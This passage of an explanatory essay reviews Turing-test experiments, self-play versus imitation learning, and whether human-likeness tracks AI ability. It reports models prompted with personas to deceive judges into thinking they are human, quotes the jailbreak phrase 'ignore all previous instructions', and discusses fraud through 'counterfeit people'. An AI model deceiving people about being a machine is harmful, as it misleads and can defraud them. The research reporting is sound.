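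OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B each played with two different prompts. The basic prompt described the Turing test and its rules, included some recent news, and instructed the model to convince the judge that it was human. The persona prompt also instructed the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4o, with the basic prompt, and ELIZA served as comparisons. The table gives the share of games in which judges picked the machine as the human.

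| Machine | Students | Online participants | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if judges do not pick the human significantly more often than chance. A machine can also pass because the judges are careless or there are too few games. The judges found the human in 77% of the games against ELIZA, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the results. The number of games is a more serious concern for LLaMa among the students, where it won 49 of 108 games, which is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 55%. The evidence for GPT-4.5 is much stronger, since it beat its human opponents significantly more than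 half the time in both groups.

Judges in the earlier games had only five minutes to divide between two conversations, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each with 205 online participants. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5 and kept the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Tripling the time therefore did not enable judges to tell the human from either language model, though it may have helped them a little. LLaMa is the only language model that played at both lengths, and its score among online participants fell from 65% to 56%. A difference that large would occur by chance about one time in nine even if the extra ten minutes had no effect. GPT-5's score is lower than GPT-4.5's, but as Temtsin and colleagues note, nobody can tell whether the longer games or the change of model is responsible.

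### Why 73% is not a tie

The judges of GPT-4.5 did worse than chance, whereas judges who couldn't tell the machine from the person would have been right about half the time. A judge who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time, so the conversations contained substantial information about which witness was the machine, but the judges drew the wrong conclusion from it. A machine that won every game would pass by Jones and Bergen's rule, yet a judge who knew about this pattern could identify it every time by reversing the verdict.

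The total variation distance, TV, gives a rough idea of how far GPT-4.5 was from being indistinguishable. It is the largest gap between how often the machine and people produce any given set of conversations. In a three-party test the judge has to tell two arrangements apart, human on the left with machine on the right, or the other way round. To get from one to the other, we can swap the witnesses' behaviour one at a time, and each swap changes the probabilities by at most TV. The two arrangements are therefore at most 2 × TV apart, and if the two conversations are independent,

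accuracy of the best possible judge ≤ ½ + ½(2 × TV) = ½ + TV.

The reversed verdicts are right 73% of the time, so the total variation distance is at least 0.23. This means GPT-4.5 in its persona produced some kind of conversation at least 23 percentage points more often than people did.

Jones and Bergen acknowledge the difficulty and answer that people also differ in how human they seem. If two people competed as witnesses, one might win most of the games because of her personality or her way of writing. Judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and some witnesses fit the idea of a person better than others. A machine can then be better than people at seeming human, just as it might be better at writing poems.

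I think this works as a defence of GPT-4.5's acting. The model played the same introverted teenager in 254 games, and a real one might have won as many of them.

 

But anyone who uses this defence can no longer claim that the machine is indistinguishable from people in general. The experiment shows that GPT-4.5 could play a person who was more convincing than most of the people it was compared with.

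### What the judges went by

Dennett's quick-probe argument assumes that judges will use their freedom to ask anything. Jones and Bergen sorted the games by strategy and found that most judges had not. Judges made small talk in 61% of games, for example about the witness's job or day, and asked about opinions, feelings and the like in 50%. Only 12% of games included a question that tested knowledge or reasoning, although Turing had expected questions about chess and arithmetic.

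Questions about the weather and human experiences were popular, but judges who asked them were among the least accurate. This may be because models are trained on so many descriptions of experiences such as being in love. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to make a model abandon its role. Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better judges in other ways.

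Judges mostly explained their verdicts by citing writing style or how the conversation flowed, and some had only a gut feeling. Ignorance was one of the best signs that a witness was human. One judge who chose correctly wrote of the witness, "They didn't know something that any AI should know." Ignorance lowers a score on an exam, but in this test it helped the human witness, and a model had to feign it to win.

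Some judges also chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. ELIZA scored about as well as GPT-4o did with the basic prompt. Yet GPT-4o can write computer programs and translate between languages, while ELIZA can only turn what the judge has typed into stock replies. So the score does not measure general intelligence, at least at the lower end of the scale.

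### What the persona prompt changed

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73% without changing the model. GPT-4.5's general intelligence was the same under both prompts, so the difference between failing and passing came from what it displayed. Part of the prompt told the model that it did not have broad knowledge of the world, which suited judges who saw ignorance as a human trait. A prompt from the earlier two-party work told the model to be "pretty bad at math", and Temtsin and colleagues compare that instruction to Goostman posing as a 13-year-old boy.

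Jones and Bergen don't think the persona prompt undermines the pass. Every program needs instructions, and a language model with none would fail trivially because it would identify itself as an AI. Developers could also train the persona into a model so that it needed no prompt. They also argue that tricks can't fully explain the result, because the machine has to look more human than a real person in the same game.

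A pass depends on the system as well as the prompt. The same prompt would be useless to ELIZA, which cannot follow a conversation, let alone invent a plausible life and stick to it. No program could do these things well enough before large language models, and a pass is good evidence that a system can do them. That is still far short of general intelligence, since someone can chat for five minutes as an incurious teenager without showing any ability to plan a project or learn a new subject.

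Without the persona, the models failed although the basic prompt told them that they were in a Turing test. They did not work out for themselves that slang and gaps in knowledge would help. Jones and Bergen had to supply those ideas, and they chose this persona prompt after trying five prompts on seven models. A model that could pass on the basic prompt would have shown more insight into people than GPT-4.5 did.

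Jones and Bergen suggest reading the test as a measure of human-likeness, not as a direct test of intelligence. It measures even human-likeness only indirectly, because each verdict depends on what the judge expects of people and machines. In 1950, a lack of intelligence would probably have been the main sign of a machine. Now that computers are good at chess and arithmetic, judges look for other differences. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, include the 73% result in their case for human-level intelligence, according to ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까*.

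The result also shows that a model can stand in for a person in a short conversation without the other person noticing, which Jones and Bergen call substitutability. The model can therefore make people believe something false about what they are talking to. Companies could use such models for work that involves only brief exchanges, and criminals could use them for fraud. Dennett warned in 2023 about "counterfeit people", and Jones and Bergen take up the comparison with counterfeit money. If fakes become common enough, people may value real conversation less.

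### Experiments in which the machine lost

Temtsin and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with an older model, GPT-4-Turbo. They say they followed Turing's 1950 description more closely than anyone before them, and they ran both his parlour game, in which a judge tries to tell a man from a woman, and the version with a machine. Each game had 37 trials at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with the judge in one room, the witnesses in another and no time limit. Judges correctly told the man from the woman in only 16 of 37 trials, but they identified the computer in 36 of 37. To pass on the comparison Turing proposed, the machine should mislead judges about as often as the man does. It misled them once, while the men misled them 21 times.

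The model and the prompt are a more likely explanation than game length for GPT-4-Turbo's failure in Temtsin and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4o, a later model, also lost badly when it had no persona. The prompt for GPT-4-Turbo specified formal language in answers of up to two sentences, with frequent grammatical errors, which is an odd way for a student to chat. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why others have reported passes, and their own judges did take longer than five minutes, about 14 on average when one witness was a computer. But they found no significant effect of a game's length on whether the judge was right, and models with a persona still did well in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4-Turbo failed under these instructions, but it doesn't show that claims about GPT-4.5 are premature.

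In the other contrary three-party study, judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten games that lasted seven minutes each. Its author concluded that ChatGPT-4 had a 0.98% probability of passing. That number is

10 × (½)¹⁰ = 10/1024 ≈ 0.98%,

which is the chance that ten judges who were only guessing would get exactly nine right. It says how surprising the result would be if the judges could not tell the difference, and it is not the probability that ChatGPT-4 will pass. Ten games are enough to suggest that these judges were not guessing, but too few to say much about how good they were.

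### Captions, colours and eye movements

*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026, covers much more than conversation. The researchers collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, and 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges then took part in 72,191 tests. In most tests, the judge read a single answer or a finished conversation and could not ask questions.

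The study's measure of detectability is the average of two figures, the share of human answers that judges correctly call human and the share of AI answers that they correctly call AI. It is 50% if judges can't tell the difference and 100% if they always can. The preprint, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues' *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives these results for human judges:

| Task | Human answers called human | AI answers called AI | Average |
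|---|---|---|---|
| Captions for pictures | 67% | 46% | about 57% |
| Word associations | 58% | 47% | about 53% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | about 57% |
| Main colour of a picture | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Objects in a picture | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | about 57% |

All six averages are close to 50%, but this does not mean that the systems see and talk as people do. In the eye-movement test, Zhang and colleagues sometimes showed judges a pattern laid over the wrong picture, and in those cases the judges did no better than chance at spotting machine patterns. Most people don't know how eyes move across a photograph, and a program can pass such a test because the judges don't know what to look for.

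For picture captions, where standard measures of quality exist, the study found little relationship between how good a model's captions were and how often they passed for human. A model called GIT wrote captions that scored higher than those of a model called BLIP, but BLIP's fooled more judges. In the conversation task, the early chatbot Blenderbot was slightly better at passing for human than ChatGPT-3.5. When Blenderbot talked to another AI, judges called it human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for conversations between two people. These results suggest that passing is not a reliable sign of general ability, since the better systems were often not the better impostors.

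Simple computer programs could often spot AI answers that people missed. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into groups, on answers already marked as human or AI. On word associations, the classifier recognised 91% of the machine answers and people recognised 47%, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Can You Spot the Bot?*. The chatbot Blenderbot was the hardest for people to catch but the easiest for the classifier, so it evidently resembled people's idea of human conversation more than it resembled the real thing.

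This comparison favors the classifiers, which had seen many labeled examples while most of the human judges had seen none. When Zhang and colleagues gave the classifiers only as many examples as people received in a separate training experiment, people did better on captions, the classifiers still did better on word associations, and the two did about equally well on conversation.

Language models without such training make poor judges. Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026) describes an experiment at Université Paris Cité in which seven models each asked a hidden witness up to ten questions. They recognised real people in 123 of 140 tests, but caught an AI with minimal instructions in only 3 of 49, and never caught one with a detailed persona. They answered "human" in 218 of the 238 tests, which is nearly the opposite of Turing's worry that jurors would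 say "machine" every time.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a live three-party test in which judges could ask anything they liked. Judges identified GPT-3.5-Turbo every time. It sometimes refused a question on the grounds that it was an AI, which is a result of safety training and is weak evidence about its ability. The researchers then tried LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards off. Judges made mistakes in these 188 trials, though they got better at detecting the machine as the conversation went on. Machines evidently pass much more easily when judges only read a transcript, and some of their success in the larger study must come from judges having no chance to follow up a suspicion.

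### Imitating one particular person

A generic young person can have almost any tastes and memories. Imitating someone the judge knows is harder, and *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) proposes this as a test called the Personal Imitation Game. A judge chats with a person she knows and with an impostor pretending to be that person, and has up to ten minutes to decide which is which.

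Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to impersonate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that person's private messages, and tested it on 20 friends and colleagues. In ten rounds the system competed with a friend who was also pretending to be the author, and judges preferred the system in seven. In 20 rounds it competed with the real author, whom judges picked in 13. Neither result differs significantly from chance, but this doesn't show that the system was as convincing as the real author, because 13 out of 20 is compatible with judges being right anywhere from 43% to 82% of the time. The researchers acknowledge this and present the game as their main contribution.

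The rules also help the impostor by limiting players to a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and banning questions about shared memories. A friend who could ask "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" would usually be able to identify the impostor at once. In a related study that Wellyanto and colleagues describe, acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely a particular person was to have written them. Current methods failed against the acquaintances but did far better against strangers, so how well a machine passes depends heavily on what the judge already knows.

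### Lay judges and short conversations

Gary Marcus and the philosopher Toby Ord object that short chats with non-expert judges set a low bar. The evidence mostly supports them. Jones and Bergen's students, who could ask human witnesses about campus life and current slang, were more accurate than the online participants. In Zhang and colleagues' language tests, 33 AI experts recognised AI answers more often than other judges did but were no better at recognising human ones. Most judges in the three-party experiments never asked a hard question.

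Some results point the other way. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made judges more accurate, and that 15 minutes were not enough to expose a model with a persona. But using a chatbot every day doesn't necessarily teach someone how to make one fail. The judges also had no practice with feedback and no reward for being right, and Jones and Bergen suggest that either might improve accuracy.

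The objection is strong against treating these passes as sufficient evidence of general intelligence, because Dennett's argument needs judges who probe. But it does little to weaken the claim about deception. Online fraud usually targets ordinary people in short conversations. They have no particular reason to suspect a machine, so they are easier to fool than a judge in a Turing test.

None of these experiments had expert judges hold long conversations with a language model. The Loebner Prize had expert judges and games of up to 25 minutes, but it ended before modern chatbots arrived. Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit but excluded experts, in keeping with Turing's wishes. Zhang and colleagues' experts judged short answers and finished conversations. Jones and Bergen list hour-long games and expert judges as future work.

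The time these tests take may be part of the reason. Researchers need about 190 games to distinguish, by the usual statistical standards, judges who are right 60% of the time from judges who are guessing. If each game lasts an hour and occupies an expert judge and a human witness, testing a single model takes about 380 hours of people's time. The two-hour interviews that some bets and forecasts require would double that.

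## Whether machines surpass people by imitating them first

GPT-4.5 could play a convincing human because it had learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Whether machines must learn from people to surpass them is a separate question. If they must, resembling people could be a stage on the way to superhuman AI, even though passing a Turing test proves little about the machine.

### Three ways to build a superhuman machine

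Whole brain emulation depends on resemblance more than any other proposal. In their 2008 report *Whole Brain Emulation*, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described scanning a particular brain in fine detail, using the scan to build a software model of its cells and connections, and running the model on a computer. This would succeed if the model behaved in essentially the same way as the original brain. A good enough emulation of one person would keep her memories and associations, so it would recognise "butter" faster after "bread" and could tell a friend what he gave her for her last birthday.

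With brain emulation, the machine first matches a person, and hardware then makes it superior. An emulation running a thousand times as fast as a brain would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, and its owners could run many copies. Kurzweil's inference from equal to superior works well for emulations. Its doubtful premise was that the machine understands what a person understands, and a successful emulation meets that condition by definition, at least as far as behaviour can show.

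Nobody is close to building an emulation of a human brain. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, or roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what an emulation would need, such as how each connection changes with experience.

Language models copy people more loosely. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, mostly written by people. This is imitation learning, or training a system to reproduce what people did or wrote. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. The score may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a program the model wrote passes its tests.

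In self-play, a program learns by reinforcement from games against itself and needs no human examples. Go is the best game for comparing self-play with imitation, because DeepMind tried both.

### Go with and without human teachers

AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, started by imitating people. Aske Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020) explains that DeepMind trained a neural network on 28 million positions from human games until it chose the same move as the human player 57% of the time. Playing without look-ahead, this network won 11% of its games against Pachi, a strong conventional program. After a day of training against versions of itself, it won 85%.

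AlphaGo used its weaker network, which imitated human play, to suggest moves for its search. The developers guessed that this worked better because that network had learned a wide range of plausible moves from people's games, while the stronger network concentrated on a single move. Plaat finds the choice surprising and thinks nobody fully understands it.

The next version did not train on human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe a network that began by playing at random. For each move, the network guided a search of possible continuations, which usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. DeepMind then trained the network to choose moves more like the search's and to predict the winner. This improved the next search, and the cycle repeated.

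After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It had overtaken that version after 36 hours, whereas the older version had trained for months.

DeepMind also trained a comparable network on professional games, which makes it possible to separate the effect of human examples from that of a better design. According to Dominik Klein's *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the human-trained network was stronger at first, but the self-taught one overtook it after about 20 hours and finished about 500 Elo points ahead. A lead of that size corresponds to an expected score of about 95 points in 100 games. The human-trained network remained better throughout at predicting moves in professional games, but the self-taught network was better at predicting who would win them.

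*Neural Networks for Chess* takes AlphaGo Zero's failures to predict professional moves as better proof of superhuman strength than the matches against Lee Sedol. These failures can't be proof by themselves, because a beginner would also predict the moves badly. The match results show that AlphaGo Zero's disagreements with professionals didn't come from weakness.

Self-play did produce some resemblance to people. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered joseki, the standard corner sequences that Go players study, without having seen a human play them. It later came to prefer variations outside traditional theory. People and the program presumably both found joseki because the sequences work, so the resemblance here resulted from growing skill rather than causing it.

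*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to two more games. Its program, AlphaZero, replaced the handcrafted knowledge in earlier chess programs with what it learned from its own games. Superhuman play in three games without human teachers shows that imitation isn't necessary in every field, but not that it is unnecessary for general intelligence. AlphaZero needed a separately trained network for each game, and it had the rules, an unlimited supply of games and a definite result at the end of each one.

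### Why language models start with people

Self-play in Go can begin from random moves because even a random game has a winner, so there is something to learn from the first game onwards. Mathematical proofs are different. Suppose a proof is 100 tokens long and a program chooses each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. The chance that it writes one particular proof is

1/50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁴⁷⁰.

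Several other proofs might also be correct, but far too few to matter. The program would never receive a reward, so it would have nothing to reinforce. A model trained on thousands of human proofs might succeed once in a hundred attempts, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes.

Imitation therefore solves the problem of getting started. It only has to be good enough to succeed occasionally, and a model can reach that level without being able to convince any judge that it is a person. Other methods would also work. For example, a designer could begin with one-line proofs and make the problems longer as the program improved, much as self-play always supplies opponents about as good as the learner.

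David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, expect imitation to become less important. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that agents will become superhuman "by learning predominantly from experience". They say that in mathematics, coding and science, "the knowledge extracted from human data is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*). New theorems and technologies aren't in the data, because nobody has thought of them yet.

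Silver and Sutton also worry that human judgment can hold a machine back even after it stops copying human work. If human raters score a plan by reading it, the machine learns to write plans that raters like, and it can't discover a better one that they fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton would rather score the plan by what happens when someone carries it out. They add that a machine trained to reason like people of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and would have had to test its ideas against the world to do better.

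Their example of the new approach is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated around 100 million more through reinforcement learning, with a program checking each step. AlphaProof still started with human examples and wrote in a formal language that mathematicians had invented.

### What training in 2025 and 2026 shows

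In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published an experiment in which it trained a language model on mathematics and programming problems by reinforcement learning alone. The model had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, but it was shown no worked human solutions at this stage. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and in the required format. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the model's success rate rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It also learned to write longer chains of reasoning and to go back and check earlier steps.

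This model, R1-Zero, also became harder to read and mixed languages within one piece of reasoning. For R1, the more polished model released at the same time, DeepSeek added several thousand readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered performance, which is direct evidence that reasoning the way a person would write it down is a slightly different goal from getting the answer right.

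Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds. In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when given hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues inferred that the training had made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already produce, without expanding the range of problems they could solve. If so, the imitation stage would limit what a model can solve, and reinforcement learning would only help it reach that limit.

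A month later, Nvidia researchers reported a counterexample. They trained a small model with reinforcement learning for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. It improved most on the tasks where the original had been weakest. This suggests that the limit Yue and colleagues found comes from short training on familiar problems rather than from reinforcement learning in general. Both groups used models much smaller than the leading ones, so neither result shows how far the largest training runs of 2026 go beyond human text.

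Companies have moved more of their computing to reinforcement learning. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from text. That is the company's own description, and computing time doesn't measure how much a model learns. Still, a few years earlier, reinforcement learning had been a last step that used comparatively little computing and made chatbots polite and helpful.

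Silver wants to go further. Physics World reports him telling an audience in Heidelberg that giving AI existing human knowledge "doesn't really answer the deepest question", which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to use no pretraining or human data, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Sequoia, an investor in the company, hopes such a system will rediscover language and science, but this hasn't happened yet. If the company succeeds, it will have shown that general intelligence doesn't depend on imitating people. So far, the only systems that can discuss almost anything learned from human text.

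### Predicting people can be harder than being one

Language models start with human text, so it matters whether imitation by itself stops at human level. Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues that the intuitive comparison to a student who only copies, and so could never surpass the teacher, is wrong about what the models are learning to do.

Predicting a text can take much more ability than producing it. Suppose a web page lists two prime numbers after their product, as in "8051, 83, 97". The author only had to multiply 83 by 97, but a model that reads from left to right sees 8051 first and has to factor it to predict what follows. If the product had hundreds of digits, writing the list would still be easy, but no known method could factor the product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

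Ordinary writing has the same property. The results section of a scientific paper records what the researchers saw, but a model can predict it only by working out how the experiment would go. An author may spend hours polishing a paragraph that the model has to predict word by word, with a fixed amount of computing for each. People make mistakes without trying, but a model has to know a good deal about a particular person to predict which mistake they will make. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress playing an error-prone character, who can get every error right without being error-prone herself.

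The argument shows that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level, but not that any model will improve that far. Commenters on the post objected to its claim that a language model's task is "harder than being an actual human", since people also face tasks that nobody can do perfectly. Nobody can play perfect chess, for example, but attempting it doesn't make a beginner superhuman. Another commenter replied in the post's defense that this is true of practically all tasks but that many people get it wrong, and Yudkowsky confirmed that he had meant the claim this way.

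He also concluded that models trained this way would probably not think as people do. That is less certain, because a training task doesn't determine how a system performs it. Scott Alexander points out in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that brains can also be described as predictors of their next sensory input.

Language models already predict text better than people do. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to guess the next token of ordinary web text, and the people did consistently worse than even the smaller versions of GPT-3. Those models were bad at arithmetic and easily lost track of an argument. A model can evidently be superhuman at predicting text and still be far worse than people at most of what the text is about.

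Imitation can also keep a model from performing as well as it could. A good predictor given the first half of a weak student's essay will write a weak second half, because that is what the student would have done, even if the predictor has learned enough to write a much better one. To get its best answer, someone has to prompt or train it to produce a good answer instead of a likely one.

### Students who outplay their teachers

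A machine that imitates people can also surpass them in a more modest way, by leaving out their mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language-model-style networks to predict moves in chess games from the website Lichess. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The networks received the moves as text, with no board and no rules. To measure their strength, the researchers had each network play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three levels.

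The first two networks reached a rating of around 1500, well above that of any player in their training games. The third did not exceed 1500.

The result depended on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a network plays each move, including blunders, as often as it predicts the players would. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, such a network can't beat the best of the players it learned from, because its expected score is the average of theirs. Near a temperature of zero, the network almost always plays the move it predicts is most likely. Suppose players find the right move 40% of the time and make each of six different blunders 10% of the time. A network at temperature 1 will also be right 40% of the time, while one near zero will almost always be right.

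In effect, the network holds a vote among the players. Take three players who each choose the better of two moves 60% of the time, independently of one another. At least two of them will be right with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, although no member does better than 60%. With 101 such players, it would be right about 98% of the time. In general, if each of three players is right with probability p, voting changes the success rate by

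(p³ + 3p²(1 − p)) − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

which is positive only when p is above one half. If the players are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35.2% of the time. When there are more than two moves to choose from, the right one has to be the most common choice but needn't have more than half the votes.

Voting also fails when the players make the same mistakes. If three players are each right 60% of the time and always agree, their vote is also right 60% of the time. If everyone goes wrong in the same fifth of positions, no number of voters can be right more than 80% of the time. A vote can also be worse than its best member. If one player is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, the majority is right 79.2% of the time, so asking only the first player would be better.

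The need for varied mistakes may explain why the third network failed. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that players' choices in a given position became less varied as the rating limit rose. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is much like one rated 1500 who blunders at random, but that random blunders alone don't separate a 1500 player from a 2000 player, because players rated 1500 also share gaps in understanding.

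Combining specialists gives a larger gain. Imagine a doctor, a lawyer and an engineer answering multiple-choice questions with four options. Each always knows the answer in her own field and guesses in the other two. On questions spread evenly across the fields, each scores 50%. But on a medical question, the doctor's certainty and the others' lucky guesses give the right answer an average probability of

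(1 + ¼ + ¼)/3 = ½,

against ⅙ for each wrong answer. A model that learns from all three and picks the most likely answer will be right every time. This is one way language models can know more than any single person without any new discovery, and it helps explain why their breadth was superhuman long before their reasoning was.

People often share a misconception about what they don't know, whereas the example assumes that they guess at random. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested language models on questions that many people get wrong because of superstitions and myths, and found that the largest models were generally the least truthful. Better imitation had made them better at repeating common errors. GPT-4 did much better on this test after OpenAI trained it on human feedback, which is another case of a model improving once it was trained to do something other than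 produce likely text.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. Their networks could choose the best of what weak players already did. AlphaGo Zero found moves outside traditional theory by trying them and learning whether they won.

### Whether human-likeness falls as ability rises

If imitation takes machines only part of the way, we might expect the best of them to become less like people. In language, some of the evidence comes from how long people take to read each word. Readers slow down at words they don't expect, and psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal,

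surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word in its context).

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one eighth has 3 bits. If a language model's probabilities match people's expectations, its surprisals should predict people's reading times.

In 2023, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler tested 13 models of different sizes from two families. Within each family, the larger models were better at predicting text but worse at predicting how long people took to read it. For example, they underestimated the time people would spend on names. Large models are trained on so much text that they can predict even obscure names fairly well, while a human reader may be seeing such a name for the first time.

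Later work supports the finding but changes what it means. Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained to follow instructions often predicted human reading behaviour worse than the same models before that training. But in 2025 they found that predictions extracted from large models' layers before the last fitted human reading at least as well as small models' predictions did. So a large model still computes something like the more human-like expectations before it reaches a final prediction that is better than a person's.

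In vision, too, networks have become more accurate without becoming more humanlike. In 2022, Thomas Fel and colleagues compared the parts of a picture that 84 image-recognition networks relied on with the parts that people relied on. They found that as networks had become more accurate, the match had become worse. In 2023, Drew Linsley and colleagues found that as networks had become more accurate on ImageNet, they had also become worse at predicting the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex.

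Accuracy and human-likeness can improve together. In Fel and colleagues' own experiment, networks trained to attend to the parts of a picture that people find important became both more human-like and more accurate. In 2025, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues reported in *Nature* that adjusting vision models to match people's judgments of similarity also helped them learn from a few examples and cope with unfamiliar kinds of images. The earlier trend still describes networks whose developers were aiming only at accuracy, but it doesn't apply to all capable machines.

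In chess, the difference between playing well and playing like a person is easy to measure. Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues built Maia, a family of neural networks trained to predict human moves, using Lichess games by players at nine skill levels. In their 2020 paper, the best versions predicted the human's move slightly more than half the time. Stockfish, which is far stronger, matched it at most about 40% of the time. Limiting how many moves ahead Stockfish searched made it weaker, but it still didn't model weak players well because it didn't make the same kinds of mistakes.

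Newer programs narrow the gap by combining the two approaches. Allie, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere presented in 2024, learned from human games and adds a limited search in positions where people tend to think longer. It can play close to its opponent's level across a wide range of ratings. Its designers had to aim for this, though, and matching an opponent's level would be of no use to a designer who only wanted to win.

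### A model built to behave like people

The most ambitious attempt to train a general system to behave like people is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in July 2025. They started with a version of Meta's Llama that has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They trained it further on text records of more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, including gambling, memory tests and simple games.

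Centaur was better than Llama without the additional training at predicting the choices of people who weren't in its training data. In nearly every experiment, it also predicted them better than the theories psychologists had designed for that kind of task. It still did well when the researchers changed the story around a task or the task's structure. A smaller model with the same training was nearly as good on familiar experiments but did less well on unfamiliar ones. General ability therefore helped Centaur predict people, whereas Oh and Schuler found the opposite in reading. The difference is that Binz and colleagues had trained Centaur on human behaviour in order to predict it.

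Some psychologists doubt that Centaur behaves like a person outside such tests. In a memory test run by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, it repeated up to 256 digits, while people can usually repeat about seven. When told to react as fast as possible, it gave reaction times of a millisecond, which is too fast for any nervous system. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed or replaced the instructions for some of the tasks, and Centaur still often made the choices people had made under the original instructions. It seems to have relied partly on patterns in the answers instead of understanding the instructions.

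These criticisms count against calling Centaur a model of the human mind, but they don't undo the result on predicting choices, which Binz and colleagues tested on people whose data Centaur hadn't been trained on. In 2025, Sabrina Namazova and colleagues found a related weakness. Centaur predicts a person's next choice well when it is given that person's earlier ones. When it takes part in an experiment by itself, with its own earlier choices as the history, its behaviour moves away from what people do.

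## Where human performance stops working as a measure

Most developers want a model that does a task at least as well as people do, while few want one that makes the same choices as people in psychology experiments. They therefore report progress by comparing the model's scores with human scores. This works while models are far behind people, but as they catch up, the comparison depends increasingly on who took the test and how hard its questions are.

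### The choice of human

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI contests. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes testing candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public, who earned at least $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each puzzle they solved.

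The human average people usually quote is 60%. Chollet and colleagues report 62% for all 13,405 attempts during testing, and 66% or 75% depending on how one aggregates the results. They also report 100% for the final set, because they dropped any puzzle that fewer than two people had solved.

The 100% also describes a group. Suppose ten people try a puzzle and each has a 60% chance of solving it, independently of the others. The chance that fewer than two succeed is

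0.4¹⁰ + 10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹ ≈ 0.0017,

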